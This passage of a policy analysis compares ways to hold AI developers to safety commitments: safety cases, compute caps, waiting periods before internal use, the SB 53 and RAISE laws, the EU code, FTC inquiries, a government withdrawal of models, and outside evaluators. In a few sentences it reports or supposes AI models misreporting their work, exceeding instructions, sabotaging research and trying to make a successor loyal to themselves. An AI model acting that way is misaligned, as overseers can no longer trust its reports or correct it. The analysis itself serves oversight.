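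Loose standards also leave room for favouritism. A regulator could reject an argument from a company it disliked and accept a similar one from another, and the bias would be hard to prove. A compute cap is the same for everyone. A regulator could still take a bribe to ignore a breach, but whether a company's chips exceeded the limit would not depend on the regulator's judgement.

The argument for safety cases is that they are the only one of these measures that deals directly with danger. A reckless company can comply with a 15 per cent cap. If a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to the model itself, the company needs to withdraw that model, and slowing all research slightly would be a poor substitute. The August proposal makes this point and adds that an assessor can reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, which a cap cannot do. OpenAI, for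 example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its work and exceeded its instructions. A waiting period would still have allowed OpenAI to sell the model to customers, and a compute cap would not have affected whether OpenAI released it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, takes a position between the two sides. According to elifland and romeo, he would rather block a company from using a new model internally than make it move compute away from research, and he mostly has in mind a system in which blocking depends on risk assessments. The AI Futures Project credits him with inspiring its floor for published safety research, so he isn't against counting compute in general.

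There is a good argument for blocking a model's internal use, however the company decides when to do so. A model that isn't doing AI research cannot sabotage that research or shape its successor. A compute cap limits how much research a dangerous model can do but still lets it take part. A wait before internal use may also let the public see a model before it helps build the next one, which gives outsiders time to find its faults. Hubinger's version has the same weakness as any safety case if the company's own assessors can lift the block whenever they are satisfied. A minimum wait would partly fix this, because the company could not use the model internally until the wait ended, even if an assessor gave in on the first day.

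### Checking, evading and changing the limits

Anyone can count the days in a waiting period, but checking compliance also requires knowing when the count starts and whether anyone has used the model in the meantime. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests a way to establish when the count starts. The developer would send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each version of the model, to prove which version the waiting period applied to, and could use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed.

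Checking whether anyone has used the model takes much more work. As Lifland points out, an auditor must account for all the company's computing power, because the company could run the new model on unmonitored chips. The auditor must also check that the company isn't buying the same help from outside, through a customer who has the model or from a rival with an equally good one. A waiting period therefore needs most of the record-keeping that a compute cap needs.

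The longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), concedes that its basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies wanted to evade it. It estimates that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all compute, a company reporting 15 per cent could really be using 21. By Tadepalli's formula, the extra compute would make research about 16 per cent faster, again with labour held constant, which would weaken the cap but not destroy it.

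Companies could evade a cap most easily by classifying compute used for capabilities work as something else. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. A company could also train on what its models produce for customers, so that compute classified as serving customers would also support research. The proposal would have companies report every two weeks, describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects classified as something other than capabilities work, and eventually put the figures in their financial disclosures, where lying carries legal penalties. This should deter executives from signing false statements, but it would be less effective against hundreds of engineers who each classify a doubtful project so that it doesn't count toward the cap.

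The obvious way to evade a waiting period is to improve a model in steps too small to count as a new one. annawang's design compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains add up until they trigger a new wait. Amodei does not specify what to compare a new model with in the wording he has published for the 14-day trial. Both designs also have to allow safety testing, and a company could learn a good deal about building better models from a thorough test.

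A company could evade a safety-case requirement with a persuasive argument alone, without hiding any chips. Auditors with employee-like access could catch false evidence, but companies would more often present true evidence and overstate what it proves.

Numerical limits are the easiest to change, whether to tighten or loosen them. An agency can extend a wait from 60 days to 90 in one sentence that everyone will understand, whereas tightening the standard for a safety case means explaining what a better argument would look like. Savings regulators lowered their capital requirement just as easily, twice in about 15 months. Anthropic calls its 14 days an experiment and has set no minimum for what follows it.

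Amodei's legislative proposal handles this better than Anthropic's own trial does, because the agency could lengthen the wait if a model looked dangerous but could not shorten it. If the agency did nothing, the starting figure would still apply. After 1991, American bank regulators similarly had fixed ratios as a backstop and the freedom to act sooner, which they seldom used. A company or an agency under commercial pressure would probably also seldom use its discretion, so the starting figure has to be strict enough to be useful on its own. Fourteen days is too short for that, according to every estimate published so far.

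The Bank of England's guidance suggests a way to loosen a limit without leaving the decision to people who find the limit inconvenient. The Bank named in advance the conditions that would cancel its promise, and outsiders could at least check its inflation forecasts against the figure it had given. A company could similarly say that it may raise a compute cap after an auditor confirms that its security would stop a hostile state from stealing its models. The company would then have a reason to improve its security, and its critics would know what to ask for before the cap changed.

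## Who can hold a company to its commitment

Until recently, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little beyond bad publicity. Since January 2026, California law has prohibited the largest developers from breaking theirs. In June, the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without citing any published standard. By November, the leading companies had begun letting outside evaluators work in-house. California, the federal government and the evaluators have very different powers, and each has a different effect on what a company gains or loses by being precise.

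### What the laws require

California's law, SB 53 (State of California, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025), covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new model.

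New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) closely follows California's law. The European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties, which companies can show they meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

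| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it, follow it and describe how the company "approaches" each subject (section 22757.12) | Publish it, follow it and describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject (section 1421) | Write it, follow it and give it to the European Commission |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (section 22757.13) | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger (section 1422) | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
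| Largest fine | $1 million per violation (section 22757.15) | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation (section 1427) | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |

Neither American law limits how dangerous a model may be or requires a company to pause. A developer must explain how it defines its thresholds, but in California it may define them as loosely as it likes. The European code is more demanding. Its signatories agree to define measurable tiers of risk, or other criteria where tiers don't fit, and to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable by their own standards. They also give the Commission more detail than they have to publish, so a company could disclose an exact threshold to the Commission but not to the public. That may be why xAI's current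 framework, which borrows the code's vocabulary, refers to thresholds without stating them. The Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model, which neither state law allows.

The laws are much more exact about whom they cover than about what those companies must do. Anyone with the training records can tell whether a model used more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. But a fixed amount of computing power produces a more capable model every year, and the European Union already presumes that a model poses systemic risks at a tenth of California's figure. California's law allows for this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must also consider whether people outside the company could verify that a model is covered.

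### Why exact promises carry more legal risk

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, so the framework's wording determines what the state can punish. A company that repeated Anthropic's three-day testing delay of 2024 would break the law if its framework set a specific deadline, but not if it promised only to test "regularly". The fine depends on severity and would presumably be small.

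Suppose a framework contains 20 exact promises, and the company has a 5 per cent chance of breaking each one in a given year. The company then has a 64 per cent chance of breaking the law at least once that year. If it behaves the same way but words the promises so loosely that the attorney general could prove only one breach in ten, the chance of a provable breach falls to about 10 per cent.

A cautious lawyer can also keep a company's promises exact but make them easy to meet. Anthropic's commitment to filters at least as robust as its first ones is an example. Outsiders can check such a promise, so the law can push companies towards exact but easy promises as well as vague ones, while discouraging promises that are both exact and ambitious.

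New York's requirement to describe matters "in detail", by contrast, discourages vagueness. The state's attorney general can sue a company that fails to publish a compliant document, so a company might violate the law by publishing a framework that promises only "appropriate safeguards". Nobody will know how much detail is enough until a court or the state's new AI office decides.

The fines alone are too small to explain much. A company that only just meets the $500 million revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day, so California's largest fine for a violation would be less than a day's revenue. A company could ignore that sum when deciding whether to declare a threshold that would trigger an expensive pause. Late amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes similar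 cuts in New York, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The chance of exposure probably matters more than the fine. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general and have reasonable cause to believe that it occurred. An employee can meet that test much more easily when the framework gives a date or a number. Legislators dropped a provision, described in another analysis from the California State Assembly, under which outside auditors would have checked from 2030 whether companies were following their own protocols. Without those audits, the attorney general depends on insiders, journalists and what the companies choose to report.

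### Whether companies have changed their wording

The clearest response to SB 53 is Anthropic's decision to keep two documents. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it and said that the RSP would "remain our voluntary safety policy". In a footnote to the current RSP that names SB 53, Anthropic says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, such as a threat to human existence, and deals with legal definitions elsewhere. California defines the term much more exactly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

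Anthropic says it wants to keep the RSP focused on its most important measures instead of adding every legal duty to it. That is reasonable, because a policy written to satisfy several governments would be long and hard to revise. But separating the documents also puts the company's more ambitious statements in the one that is harder to enforce. Those statements may still be partly enforceable. SB 53 defines "framework" broadly enough that the RSP could arguably count as one, and it separately forbids materially false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. Anthropic could break the law by claiming to have followed the RSP when it knew it hadn't, even if breaking the RSP was legal.

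Other changes fit the theory less well. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite since before the law passed, and for other reasons. xAI removed its numerical limits that June. The timing is consistent with companies becoming warier of exact promises, but it doesn't prove that the laws caused any particular deletion.

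Anthropic says that SB 53 ensures companies can't abandon their safety practices "quietly". That is accurate, because the law lets a company loosen its framework but requires it to publish the new text with a justification. But the company has 30 days to publish, and could operate under the looser text in the meantime. Anthropic's rule for its RSP is stricter, because it requires the company to publish changes by the day they take effect.

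In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High cyber capability, and the group said that the Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods. Clearer wording would have settled before the release whether the safeguards were required. Whether or not the allegation is correct, the dispute shows how a company accused of breaking its own rule can benefit from having written it badly.

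### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American consumer-protection law and can act without a special AI statute. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, in an investigation it began that summer. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in how it designs its models.

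The FTC can act against a statement that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It looks at the overall impression, so vague wording protects a company less than it does under SB 53. A company that let its customers believe it would pause development could mislead them even if it said otherwise in a footnote. But the FTC would have difficulty showing that the promise affected what customers bought, since few people choose a chatbot because its developer has promised to pause. The FTC is therefore better placed to enforce promises about privacy or working safeguards.

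If it does find a violation, the usual result is a settlement order that can last 20 years, with fines for breaking the order. The order could replace a company's loose promise with detailed duties that the company can't rewrite.

### The models that the government withdrew

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary programme for testing advanced models before release. The order said that it created no licensing requirement, as the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The whole public lost access to both models until 1 July, although the Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable.

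The law firm Paul, Weiss cites news reports that the government and a company using the models had found a way around some of their safeguards. The concern may well have been genuine, but no published rule specified how robust the safeguards had to be. Nineteen days without its best models also hurt Anthropic's business far more than any fine under SB 53 would have.

OpenAI responded within two weeks. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. But a White House official told CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating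 access to frontier AI models* (2026).

On the day OpenAI limited its release, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the voluntary programme effectively involuntary, which seems right. Just Security had argued earlier that month that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system without a basis in statute. The government didn't need such a system, because Anthropic's experience was enough to make OpenAI agree to a request.

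By early August officials had completed a framework for the programme, but they did not publish it. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, complains that the public knows neither its contents nor its legal basis. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the text in September. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Conner (2026), in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, notes that it is unclear even which models the framework covers.

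### What a company can learn from a hidden limit

The companies know more about the White House framework than the public does. Officials discussed it with company executives on 4 August, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report by Ramkumar (2026). The framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, but people familiar with it said that companies and the White House could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. The process for benchmarking models is classified. A company therefore has to learn much of what it needs to know from how officials treat each release.

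If the hidden limit stays fixed, a company can narrow down where it is quite quickly. Suppose officials clear models that score 50, 60 and 70 on a danger scale of 0 to 100. The company then knows that the limit is above 70. But if officials apply a different limit to each company, or change it between releases, the company can infer little from those three approvals about whether a fourth model will be cleared.

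Doubt about why officials act is more damaging than doubt about where they draw the line. Suppose a release that officials stop costs a company 100, and stronger safeguards cost 30. If officials judge only by danger, the safeguards cut the chance of being stopped from 60 to 10 per cent. They save the company 50 on average and are worth buying. Now suppose there is a chance, a, that officials decide on other grounds, such as whether they like the company, so that safeguards make no difference. The expected saving is then

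50(1 − a),

which is more than 30 only if a is below 40 per cent. Above that, the company would do better to spend the money on lobbying.

Some people already suspect that the government had other reasons for acting. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and wanted to designate it a "supply chain risk". It also warns that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". None of this shows that the June withdrawal was retaliation. But when officials keep their reasons secret, a company that lost its models because of a real danger can't easily convince its rivals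 that better safeguards would have prevented the withdrawal.

The threat made companies more careful. Ambiguity should restrain a company when someone else decides where the line is. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 and later delayed another class of tools while officials finished the framework. Limiting a model to known partners also reduces misuse. Still, OpenAI's restraint is better evidence that it deferred to the government than that its models became safer, since nothing public shows that it strengthened its safeguards because of the threat.

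The framework also exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. Paul, Weiss notes that these are the hardest models for the government to withdraw after release. A vague threat of later action works best where later action is possible, so open models would need a clear rule before release more than closed ones do.

Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review. The Center for American Progress would add a duty to disclose any restriction and a right to challenge it in court. Both changes would reduce the drawbacks of secrecy without revealing how to pass the tests, and would probably keep most of the caution that secrecy produces.

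### Outsiders who can check a judgement

Courts and officials usually act after a company has made its decision. Some outsiders can examine the decision more closely, but most have little power over it.

| | What they see | What they may publish | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Roughly what an employee sees | Their assessments, subject to the company's redactions | Access alone gives them no veto |
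| External reviewers of Risk Reports | Evidence withheld from the public | Reviews, as METR has done | No |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Regular briefings and certain Risk Reports | No stated right to publish | It can refuse to approve certain reports |

Embedded evaluators can see the most. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them employee-like access and wrote in November that their work had begun. METR, which had good access, investigated in October, a month before Anthropic declared that its research threshold had been met. METR couldn't order Anthropic to make that declaration, but its investigation had made a denial much harder to defend. However, other experts can't fully check METR's conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions.

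An evaluator's influence depends on being able to publish at least a conclusion. A company could agree in advance that it may redact evidence but never the evaluator's answer to a fixed question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company should also be unable to end the evaluator's access at short notice, because an evaluator who may lose access after a harsh finding has a reason to soften its findings.

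External reviewers of Risk Reports see less, and often later. METR found Anthropic's evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 inadequate after people had already been using the model for months, so the release didn't depend on METR's finding. The RSP originally required such a review only if a model was "highly capable" and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. The current version lists review by at least one disinterested outsider among Anthropic's plans for the automated-research threshold. In November, Anthropic declared that threshold met, but also judged that its newest model did not meet it. Outsiders can't tell from the text which of those statements determines whether Anthropic must now get a review.

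Routine checks may be more dependable. GovAI notes that a third party reviews each year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. Procedures are the most exact part of the policy, so a reviewer can check them without judging how dangerous a model is. GovAI also notes that ordinary staff can read the unredacted Risk Reports. They can therefore notice if a public report leaves out something important, and in March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that gave them more ways to raise possible violations.

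Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law under which an independent evaluator would publish a review of each developer's tests and risk reports, and the government could block or deter a dangerous deployment. Fines would depend on worldwide revenue. Even a 1 per cent fine would cost a company with $20 billion in revenue $200 million, or 200 times California's maximum for a single violation. The law would address the main weakness of each existing arrangement, since evaluators lack power and the officials who withdrew Anthropic's models lacked public rules. But someone would still have to decide what counts as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

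Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only one of the three bodies with a formal say in the company's decisions. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would choose a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Choosing directors is a strong power, but it takes effect too slowly to be of much use in the week before a release.

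The Trust gained some powers it can use more quickly in April 2026. Anthropic let it request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, which reduces the risk that Anthropic will pick a friendly one. Anthropic also promised it regular briefings. The trustees and the board must both approve any report that justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals already pose similar risks, so the trustees could block that justification by refusing.

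That veto applies only if Anthropic relies on the argument about rivals. If it concludes that a model's risks are low in themselves, it doesn't need the Trust's approval, so the rule gives managers a reason to prefer the more reassuring conclusion. The Trust could ask for an external review, but a review doesn't stop a release. The trustees also can't veto changes to the RSP, because the board only has to consult them. Anthropic could give them a more useful power by requiring their consent before it loosens a safeguard or a promised response, while leaving staff free to improve the tests.
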